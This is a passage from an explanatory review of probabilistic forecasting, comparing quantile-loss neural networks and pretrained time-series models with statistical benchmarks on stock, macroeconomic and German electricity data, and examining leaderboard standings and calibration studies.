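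An earlier draft, *Learning Probability Distributions in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Baruník and Hanus, 2022), prints the penalty with the maximum outside the sum, which may be a misprint. With the maximum there, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only max(0, F₁ − F_p), which would be zero in the example.

#### Stock returns

They tested the network on daily returns of 29 heavily traded US stocks from 2005 to 2018, with the last 327 days for testing. The benchmark was an ordered logit, a parametric model for the probabilities of ordered categories. These are the results for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The average CRPS comes from the 2022 draft and the number of stocks from the 2024 paper:

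| Network's inputs | Average CRPS, benchmark = 1 | Stocks with a better CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 0.997 | 20 of 29 |
| Five measures from one-minute prices | 0.981 | 27 of 29 |
| Both sets | 0.983 | 27 of 29 |

With the same inputs as the ordered logit benchmark, the network was hardly better, and its probabilities had a lower squared error on only 14 stocks. Deeper networks did no better. Baruník and Hanus conclude that the ordered logit misses no nonlinear patterns in these inputs.

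The gain of nearly 2% came with new inputs, such as the volatility and skewness of intraday returns. The benchmark, an ordered logit, did not include them because Baruník and Hanus considered it infeasible with so many parameters. A linear quantile regression could have used all five inputs, so the test does not show whether the gain required a neural network.

#### Growth, inflation and unemployment

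Recurrent networks were trained on 216 quarterly indicators from 1961 onwards to forecast US GDP growth, inflation and unemployment one to six quarters ahead. The benchmark was a Bayesian vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts several series from the past values of all of them. It used four factors that summarized the indicators, and it assumed normal errors.

The 2024 paper makes 162 comparisons of pinball loss between the network and the benchmark, across nine quantile levels. The network was significantly better in 52 of them at the 10% significance level, and 42 of those were for quantile levels of 0.75 or higher. Its loss for the 0.95-quantile of GDP growth was 11% to 41% lower than the benchmark's, depending on the horizon. The benchmark was significantly better in 11 comparisons, ten of them for inflation.

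The test covers only 25 quarters, though, from mid-2013 to the end of 2019. Outcomes would exceed a correct 0.95-quantile about once in that time, and there is a 28% chance that they would never exceed it. The period also had no recession and ended just before the pandemic. Baruník and Hanus report that the network's intervals were narrower than the benchmark's, and narrow intervals do well in calm periods.

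The two versions of the study also give different results. In the 2022 draft, the network's loss for the 0.9-quantile of inflation was 34% to 54% lower than the benchmark's. In the 2024 paper, for the same 25 quarters, it was between 12% lower and 25% higher. The results evidently depend on details of how the researchers fitted the two models.

### German electricity prices

Electricity prices can spike or turn negative, and their distribution changes with the weather and fuel costs. Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, trained one network for each hour of the day to output 31 probabilities. The 252 inputs included past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable generation, and prices of fuel and carbon permits. They tested the networks on 1,649 days, from June 2019 to the end of 2023.

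One benchmark was a network that outputs the four parameters of Johnson's SU distribution, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed. Two others started from LEAR, a linear regression on past prices and other inputs, with a penalty that sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero. Hanus and Baruník fitted LEAR to four windows of past data, from 56 to 1,456 days long, to get four point forecasts. One benchmark used all four forecasts as inputs to a linear quantile regression, a method called quantile regression averaging, while the other used only their average. Both regressions were fitted to the latest 182 days and produced 99 quantiles.

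The scores are average pinball losses in euros per megawatt-hour, which are half the CRPS. The network scores are for averages over several training runs:

| Forecaster | Mid-2019 to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, from a recent day's price | 3.65 | 10.46 | 23.87 | 10.57 |
| Quantile regression on four LEAR forecasts | 1.65 | 4.93 | 12.04 | 5.36 |
| Quantile regression on their average | 1.35 | 4.19 | 10.65 | 4.42 |
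| Network, Johnson's SU distribution | 1.33 | 5.69 | 13.52 | 5.26 |
| Network, 31 probabilities | 1.37 | 5.55 | 13.48 | 5.24 |
| Average of the two networks | 1.32 | 4.78 | 13.10 | 5.20 |

In the first period, the last four forecasters are too close to rank, because retraining such networks can change the score by about 0.1. From 2021 to 2023, the better quantile regression clearly did best, and the new network's loss was 18% to 33% higher. The abstract's claim that the network is more accurate than state-of-the-art benchmarks therefore doesn't hold for most of the test, and the paper also reports that linear quantile regression was significantly better in turbulent periods. Linear quantile regression was also much faster to estimate, taking about 15 minutes on 30 processor cores, while the new networks took 10 to 17 hours on 40.

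The last row averages the best of four runs of each network. If Hanus and Baruník picked those runs by their test scores, the row overstates the networks' performance.

The new network has a weakness when prices rise, because its thresholds are quantiles of past prices. If tomorrow's price is likely to exceed all of them, the network can give low probabilities of the price falling below them, but its output can't show how far above them the price will be. Hanus and Baruník saw forecasts that were somewhat too low during a rise in June 2022, and suggest that lagging thresholds may be the reason. A network that outputs quantiles directly doesn't have this limit.

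#### A second comparison

Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared 15 models on German prices from December 2023 to November 2024. Their networks had two layers of 1,024 units and normal outputs, so no network in the study trained on the pinball loss. The study instead shows how much the error assumption matters when the point forecast stays the same, because three of the models share the LEAR forecast:

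| Model | Average pinball loss | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.63 | 90.4% | 121.8 |
| Network, normal outputs | 6.39 | 81.5% | 58.8 |
| The same network, conformal intervals | 6.33 | 87.9% | 66.7 |
| Network with dropout, 30 passes | 5.90 | 87.4% | 61.4 |
| LEAR, GARCH with normal errors | 4.66 | 91.7% | 57.1 |
| LEAR, quantile regression | 4.67 | 88.6% | 54.1 |
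| LEAR, conformal intervals | 4.67 | 91.4% | 52.8 |

The three LEAR models were statistically tied, although one assumes normal errors and the other two assume no error distribution. All three beat every network by a wide margin because their point forecasts were better. LEAR's mean absolute error was €12.67, while the networks' ranged from €15.94 to €17.21.

At 98% nominal coverage, the normal assumption helped. The quantile regression's intervals were 22% wider than the GARCH intervals (€98.7 against €80.8) but covered less (96.7% against 97.6%). This may be due to scarce data, since only three or four prices a year should exceed the 0.99-quantile for any one hour of the day, and the regression needs five coefficients to predict that quantile.

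The comparison gives LEAR one advantage, because Lebedev and colleagues refitted it for every forecast but trained the networks only on data up to November 2022, in the middle of the energy crisis. Refitting can't fully explain why the networks did worse, since Hanus and Baruník updated their networks every day and these still did worse from 2021 to 2023.

Lebedev and colleagues also simulated a battery that buys and sells power within limits set by the intervals. At nominal coverages between about 35% and 85%, the battery earned the most when it used intervals from the LEAR quantile regression. Wider intervals led to fewer trades, so good coverage did not always increase earnings.

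### When dropping the assumption helped

These cases differ first in the amount of training data per weight. A network for one hour of the day, with 252 inputs and 256 units in its first layer, has 64,768 weights in that layer. Hanus and Baruník trained networks of this size or smaller on about 1,440 days. The winning quantile regression estimated two coefficients per quantile level from 182 days. It could also adapt within months when the price level changed, while the networks were still trained on four years of data.

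Networks do better when they share weights across many related series. Bojer and Meldgaard, in *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six competitions on the data-science platform Kaggle and found that ensembles of models that learn across series tended to beat models fitted to one series at a time, as they did in M4. Many of the cross-series models are boosted trees, however, so the advantage comes from sharing data rather than from using networks.

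*Assessing the performance of deep learning models for multivariate probabilistic energy forecasting* (Mashlakov, Kuronen and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that were each trained on many series at once, either 321 electricity customers or 183 European series of load, price, wind and solar power. One network predicted quantiles and another, DeepAR, assumed normal errors. The paper concluded that training one network across many series was more useful for forecasts within the day and for varied collections of series, but that results could depend heavily on tuning. No model used weather forecasts. The benchmarks were two naive forecasts and a small network that assumed normal errors, so beating them is weaker evidence than beating LEAR.

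Skewness matters when the alternative is a badly chosen family, such as a symmetric distribution for sales that are mostly zero, but much less when the alternative is a flexible family. On German prices, the network with 31 probabilities and the one with Johnson's SU distribution scored within 4% of each other in every period. In the first period, the Johnson's SU network was 7% better at the most extreme levels (up to 0.10 and from 0.90).

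How well a benchmark is implemented can determine whether a neural network appears to outperform it. Hanus and Baruník's network scored 1.37 for mid-2019 to 2020. Their benchmark, quantile regression on averaged LEAR forecasts, scored 1.66 with older code, which would have made the network 17% better. With newer software for the same method, the benchmark scored 1.35, slightly better than the network.

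## Pretrained forecasting models trained on the pinball loss

The networks in those comparisons each learned from one market or one collection of series. A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time series foundation model, learns once from a very large and mixed collection. It then forecasts a new series from its recent history "zero-shot", without further training. Google's TimesFM-3 has about 330 million weights and learned from more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, search queries and artificial series. For each future step it returns nine quantiles, from level 0.1 to 0.9 (*Foundation or Formula?* (2026)).

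For a pretrained model, the best output under the pinball loss is still a quantile, but of a different distribution. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), a report on models from the AI company Mistral, describes this distribution in Bayesian terms. Many processes could have produced the history that the network sees. The best output at level τ is the τ-quantile of their combined predictions, with each process weighted by how well it fits the history and how common it is in the training data. The forecast therefore reflects uncertainty about which process produced the history, as well as noise.

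The predicted quantile also depends on the mix of training series. Suppose a short history fits two kinds of series equally well, a calm kind with normal errors of standard deviation 1 and a volatile kind with normal errors of standard deviation 3. If the training data contain both kinds equally often, the best forecast of the 0.95 quantile is 3.8 above the mean. If they contain nine calm series for every volatile one, it is 1.9 above the mean. A user whose series are all volatile needs 4.9, so good calibration on the training mixture doesn't ensure good calibration on one user's data.

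Overfitting makes smaller networks' prediction intervals cover too few outcomes, but it should matter less for these pretrained models. TimesFM-3 was trained on about 3,000 time points per weight, although neighbouring points are far from independent.

### Why most of them output quantiles

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study of 14 pretrained models, distinguishes four designs:

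| Design | What the network gives | Training loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Parameters of a distribution, often a mixture | Negative log-likelihood | Moirai 1, Toto 1.0, Lag-Llama |
| Binned | Probabilities of ranges of values | Cross-entropy | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantile | Values at fixed levels | Pinball loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM |
| Sampling | Random paths made from noise | Flow matching or diffusion | Sundial, TimeDiT |

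The first versions of Chronos, Moirai and Toto used other designs, but later versions predict quantiles. In *t0*, a report on a family of quantile models, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) attribute the trend to quantile models being simpler and needing less computation. Toto 1.0 draws 256 samples for each forecast, which took about two hours on 12 of their test tasks, while a quantile network needs no sampling. Benchmark scoring is probably another reason, because the main leaderboards use the pinball loss at levels 0.1 to 0.9, which is nearly the same quantity that a quantile network is trained to minimize.

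Meyer and colleagues accept that sample paths are still better when it matters how future steps move together.

### One quantile head, step by step

The smaller of the two released t0 models, t0-alpha, has 102 million weights and works as follows:

1. It subtracts the running mean μ of the series, divides by the running standard deviation σ and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, arcsinh, which compresses extreme values. For a series with a mean of 28 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW, a value of 31 GW becomes arcsinh(1.5) = 1.19.
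2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 steps and passes them through a Transformer.
3. From each patch, it predicts five quantiles for each of the next 32 steps, at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The cumulative steps described earlier keep them in order.
4. It converts each quantile q back to the original units as μ + σ sinh(q).

If the lowest quantile is 0.77 and the next raw output is −1.5, the step is log(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.20, so the second quantile is 0.97. In the original units, these quantiles are 29.7 and 30.3 GW.

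The conversion in step 4 is exact because, as with logarithms, the operations in step 1 don't change which outcomes lie below a quantile. Converting a predicted mean of the transformed outcome in the same way would give a biased forecast. Quantiles are therefore convenient for a model that has to forecast both web traffic and river flow with the same weights.

The loss for one future step is

Σ_k 2 w_k ρ_{τ_k}(y, q_k),

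with y and q_k in transformed units and weights of 0.175, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.175. Each weight is the width of the range of levels closest to τ_k, so the sum approximates the CRPS of the transformed outcome. The 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles stand in for the whole tails, and nothing in training asks where the 0.99-quantile lies.

The model forecasts from every patch boundary, so a series of 8,192 steps, split into 256 patches, gives 255 training forecasts in one pass, much like the forking sequences described earlier. Unaltered real series made up 8% to 12% of the series drawn for training. The rest were artificial series or blends of real ones.

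Timestral uses 21 equally weighted quantile levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. Its head predicts the median first and builds the other quantiles outwards from it. Mistral pretrained it on artificial series alone, then added real series in a shorter second stage.

### The GIFT-Eval standings

GIFT-Eval is the benchmark that most developers report. It has more than 144,000 series, and *Morpheus-2.0* (2026), a paper on another forecasting model, counts 23 datasets and 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. The CRPS here is the weighted quantile loss averaged over the nine levels, divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task. The final score is the geometric mean over tasks. The second measure, MASE, scores only the median, again relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Petralia and colleagues list these scores as of 15 October 2026:

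| Model | Output | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Quantiles | 0.446 | 0.658 |
| TimesFM-3 | Quantiles | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| t0-beta | Quantiles | 0.474 | 0.687 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | Quantiles | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.485 | 0.698 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.489 | 0.716 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 0.490 | 0.705 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Quantiles | 0.516 | 0.728 |
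| Toto 1.0 | Mixture distribution | 0.517 | 0.750 |
| Sundial | Samples | 0.559 | 0.750 |

A newer t0 model, t0-gamma, scored 0.452, between Timestral and TimesFM-3. The ci-proto models, which are newer still, predict nine quantiles, are trained on the pinball loss, and sort the quantiles if they cross. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reports that the largest ci-proto model leads the pretrained models on fev-bench, the 100-task benchmark described earlier.

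The public leaderboard has more entries than this table. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) audited the 128 entries listed as of September. The top ten were all "agentic" pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine of them had no declared code for reproducing their results. In November, Timestral was 11th.

Small differences in rank mean little. The leaderboard sorts entries by their average rank over the tasks, and Sikder and Pillutla calculate that only differences of 6.8 places or more can be reliably detected with its datasets. Neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 places apart. An entry's average rank also depends on which other entries are included. In 141 updates, 20 pairs of top-ten entries swapped order although neither entry had changed.

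The leaderboard also doesn't record how much history each model received. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the history to 512 steps on 70 tasks, the median forecast's error rose by 15% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto 1.0 and by 6% for Moirai 2.0. For comparison, Chronos-2's MASE is 6% higher than that of Timestral, which is a year newer.

Neither score measures calibration on its own, so two studies measured it directly.

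### Calibration compared with ARIMA and N-BEATS

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five quantile models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. The baselines, ARIMA and the feed-forward network N-BEATS, were fitted to each dataset. The six datasets covered online reviews, Walmart sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents.

Their main measure is the one Chung and colleagues used, the average gap between each quantile level and the share of outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile, here calculated for levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The pretrained models' error was close to or below 5 percentage points on every dataset except patents, where all methods did badly. The pretrained models were generally better calibrated than the baselines.

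A signed measure compares the nominal coverage of central intervals with their empirical coverage. The baselines' intervals tended to cover too much. Except on patents, where they were overconfident, the pretrained models did not consistently cover too much or too little. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because the models train on a loss that rewards calibration.

The baselines may have been weak, though. In a control test on artificial series with normal noise, ARIMA's assumptions held exactly, so it could in principle have been perfect. Its point forecasts were good, but its quantiles were less well calibrated than those of the pretrained models. The problem was probably in how its intervals were estimated, so beating them is a modest achievement.

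Long forecasts were less reliable. To forecast more steps than it can predict at once, a model has to feed its own forecasts back in. Moirai 2.0 does this with a separate copy of the history for each quantile. When models used this method in chunks of 16 or 32 steps, the coverage of their intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Feeding back many random samples worked better but required more computation. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast the long horizon directly, tended to be better calibrated, and their intervals were not consistently too wide or too narrow.

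### Errors that pooling hides

The 14-model study used 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, all with short horizons, and measured calibration at three levels of detail.

The pooled error is essentially the measure that Adler and colleagues used. It combines all forecast horizons before comparing the share of outcomes below each quantile with that quantile's level, so opposite errors at different horizons can cancel. Suppose 98% of outcomes fall below the 0.9-quantile one day ahead and 82% do two days ahead. The pooled share is 90%, so the pooled error is zero. The horizon-wise error averages the absolute gaps across horizons, which gives 8 percentage points.

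The value-conditional error also groups forecasts by the predicted quantile. Of the days when the model predicts a 0.9-quantile near 33 GW, 90% should have peaks below 33 GW, and the same should hold for predictions near 28 GW. To estimate this error without choosing groups by hand, the study fits a non-decreasing curve to the hits and misses, ordered by predicted value. The result can't be smaller than the horizon-wise error, which can't be smaller than the pooled one.

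These are average errors in percentage points for some of the models:

| Model | Design | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Value-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1, large | Likelihood | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantile | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | Quantile | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | Binned | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantile | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantile | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
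| Chronos-T5, base | Binned | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | Sampling | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Other failures appear only in finer measures. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the small Moirai model had a pooled error of 0.8 points but a horizon-wise error of 9.8, because its quantiles were too high at some times of day and too low at others. When the same model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile. The case studies show the same pattern on several datasets, with high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low.

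Part of these errors is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 100 independent forecasts at each horizon would have an average measured horizon-wise error of about 3.4 points. The study found that the difference between horizon-wise and pooled error was statistically significant in 82% of model–dataset pairs, and that the further difference due to predicted values was significant in 65%. For TiRex, however, this further difference shrinks from 3.7 to 1.7 points after subtracting the amount expected from noise alone.

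Repeated values can also make a perfect forecast appear badly miscalibrated. At night, for example, solar output is always zero, so every correct quantile is zero and every outcome counts as at or below all of them. Leaving out the datasets with many repeated values barely changed the average difference due to predicted values.

### What recalibration can repair

The 14-model study then applied the relabelling method of Kuleshov and colleagues, fitting it by isotonic regression on the earliest 20% of forecasts and testing it on later ones. On average, pooled error fell by 37%, horizon-wise error by 19% and value-conditional error by 15%. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic covered 77% of the later outcomes before relabelling and 91% after.

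The method uses one map for all horizons, so it can't remove opposite errors at different horizons. In the example with shares of 98% and 82%, a higher quantile can raise the second share to 90%, but it can't lower the first. A lower quantile has the opposite problem. At least one of the two 8-point errors remains, so the average error can't fall below 4 points.

Let A be the total excess at horizons where too many outcomes lie below the quantile, B the total shortfall at the other horizons, and H the number of horizons. The pooled error is |A − B|/H and the horizon-wise error is (A + B)/H, so pooling understates the horizon-wise error by 2 min(A, B)/H. A map that raises the level leaves a horizon-wise error of at least A/H, and one that lowers it leaves at least B/H. In either case, the remaining error is at least min(A, B)/H, which is half of the original understatement.

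This limit explains only part of the disappointing result. For TiRex, pooling hides 2.9 points, so the limit is about 1.5 points, far below its horizon-wise error of 8.0. Yet recalibration cut that error by only 5%. Changes over time also seem to matter. Drawing the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period cut TiRex's horizon-wise error by 23% and raised the average reduction in pooled error across models from 37% to 67%. In practice, forecasters can't calibrate on future data, so the smaller reductions are the relevant ones.

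A separate map for each horizon would avoid the limit but leave fewer calibration examples per map. Correcting the pollution forecasts would require a map that also depends on the predicted value.

### How far the studies conflict

The t0 report seems to support the more favourable view. Over all forecast steps in GIFT-Eval, t0-alpha's 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%. The share below each of 11 quantile levels was within 1.4 points of the level. Meyer and colleagues also ran three other models on 12 tasks:

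| Model | Coverage of the 80% interval | Outcomes below the 0.01-quantile | Outcomes below the 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 79.8% | 9.1% | 88.9% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 79.8% | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| TiRex | 79.4% | 9.9% | 89.3% |
| Toto 1.0 | 78.3% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 74.4% | 0.9% | 98.4% |

For quantile levels below 0.1 or above 0.9, the software for t0-alpha and TiRex returns the 0.1- or 0.9-quantile, so a requested 98% interval covers about 80% of outcomes. Adding the exponential tails of Park and colleagues, described earlier, largely fixed this without retraining. Chronos-2 was trained on levels 0.01 and 0.99 and is nearly calibrated at both, but 15.8% of outcomes fall below its 0.1-quantile, rather than 10%.

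TiRex appears in all three studies, so its results help compare them. Its 80% intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes on the 12 tasks, while its pooled error in the 14-model study was 5.0 points. These figures can both be correct, because intervals that cover 85% of outcomes on half the tasks and 75% on the other half have an average coverage of exactly 80% but an average absolute error of 5 points. Meyer and colleagues let errors on different datasets cancel. Adler and colleagues kept datasets separate but mixed the horizons, and the 14-model study also separated horizons and predicted values.

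The two calibration studies roughly agree on the pooled measure. Adler and colleagues found errors of about 5 points or less on five of six datasets, and the 14-model study found average errors of 5.0 points for TiRex and 5.1 for Chronos-Bolt. The studies describe these similar numbers differently, partly because Adler and colleagues compared the models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, while the 14-model study had no baselines. The 14-model study's results therefore don't contradict the finding that pretrained models are better calibrated than those two methods.

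Pooling hides errors, which weakens the conclusion that the pretrained models are well calibrated. An operator who needs the interval for 6 p.m. tomorrow, on a day with a high predicted peak, is exposed to those errors. The studies also consistently show worse calibration at long horizons. Across 21 configurations, the average pooled error rose from 5.6 points for short tasks to 9.7 for long ones.

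### What the comparison shows about the loss

The quantile models lead the GIFT-Eval table, but they are also newer and have different architectures and training data. The calibration results don't clearly favour the pinball loss. The five Moirai models trained on likelihood had pooled errors of 4.8 to 5.4 points, about the same as TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, while other quantile models did worse. Chronos's error halved between the binned T5 version and the quantile-based Bolt version. But Chronos-T5 also feeds sampled values back in one step at a time, so the improvement may have little to do with the loss. Besher and colleagues also found in their own experiments that no single way of representing uncertainty was best in all settings.

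In a more controlled test, Adler and colleagues replaced only the final output layers of the five pretrained networks and trained the new layers on a common dataset. One version predicted quantiles, and the others predicted the parameters of a normal distribution, a Student's t-distribution or a mixture of four families. The quantile, Student's t and mixture versions had very similar calibration errors on all six datasets. The normal version was clearly worse in most cases, and its intervals were too wide.

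Heavy-tailed errors would produce this result. If the errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the rare large errors widen a normal distribution with the correct variance so much that its 80% interval covers 89% of outcomes and its 40% interval covers 57%. A t-distribution or a mixture can put more probability in the tails without widening the centre. As with German electricity prices, assuming a flexible family worked about as well as assuming none.

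All five networks had already learned their internal features while predicting quantiles, so the test shows only that a likelihood-based output can be equally well calibrated on top of those features. A network trained on likelihood from the start might not have learned features that are as good.
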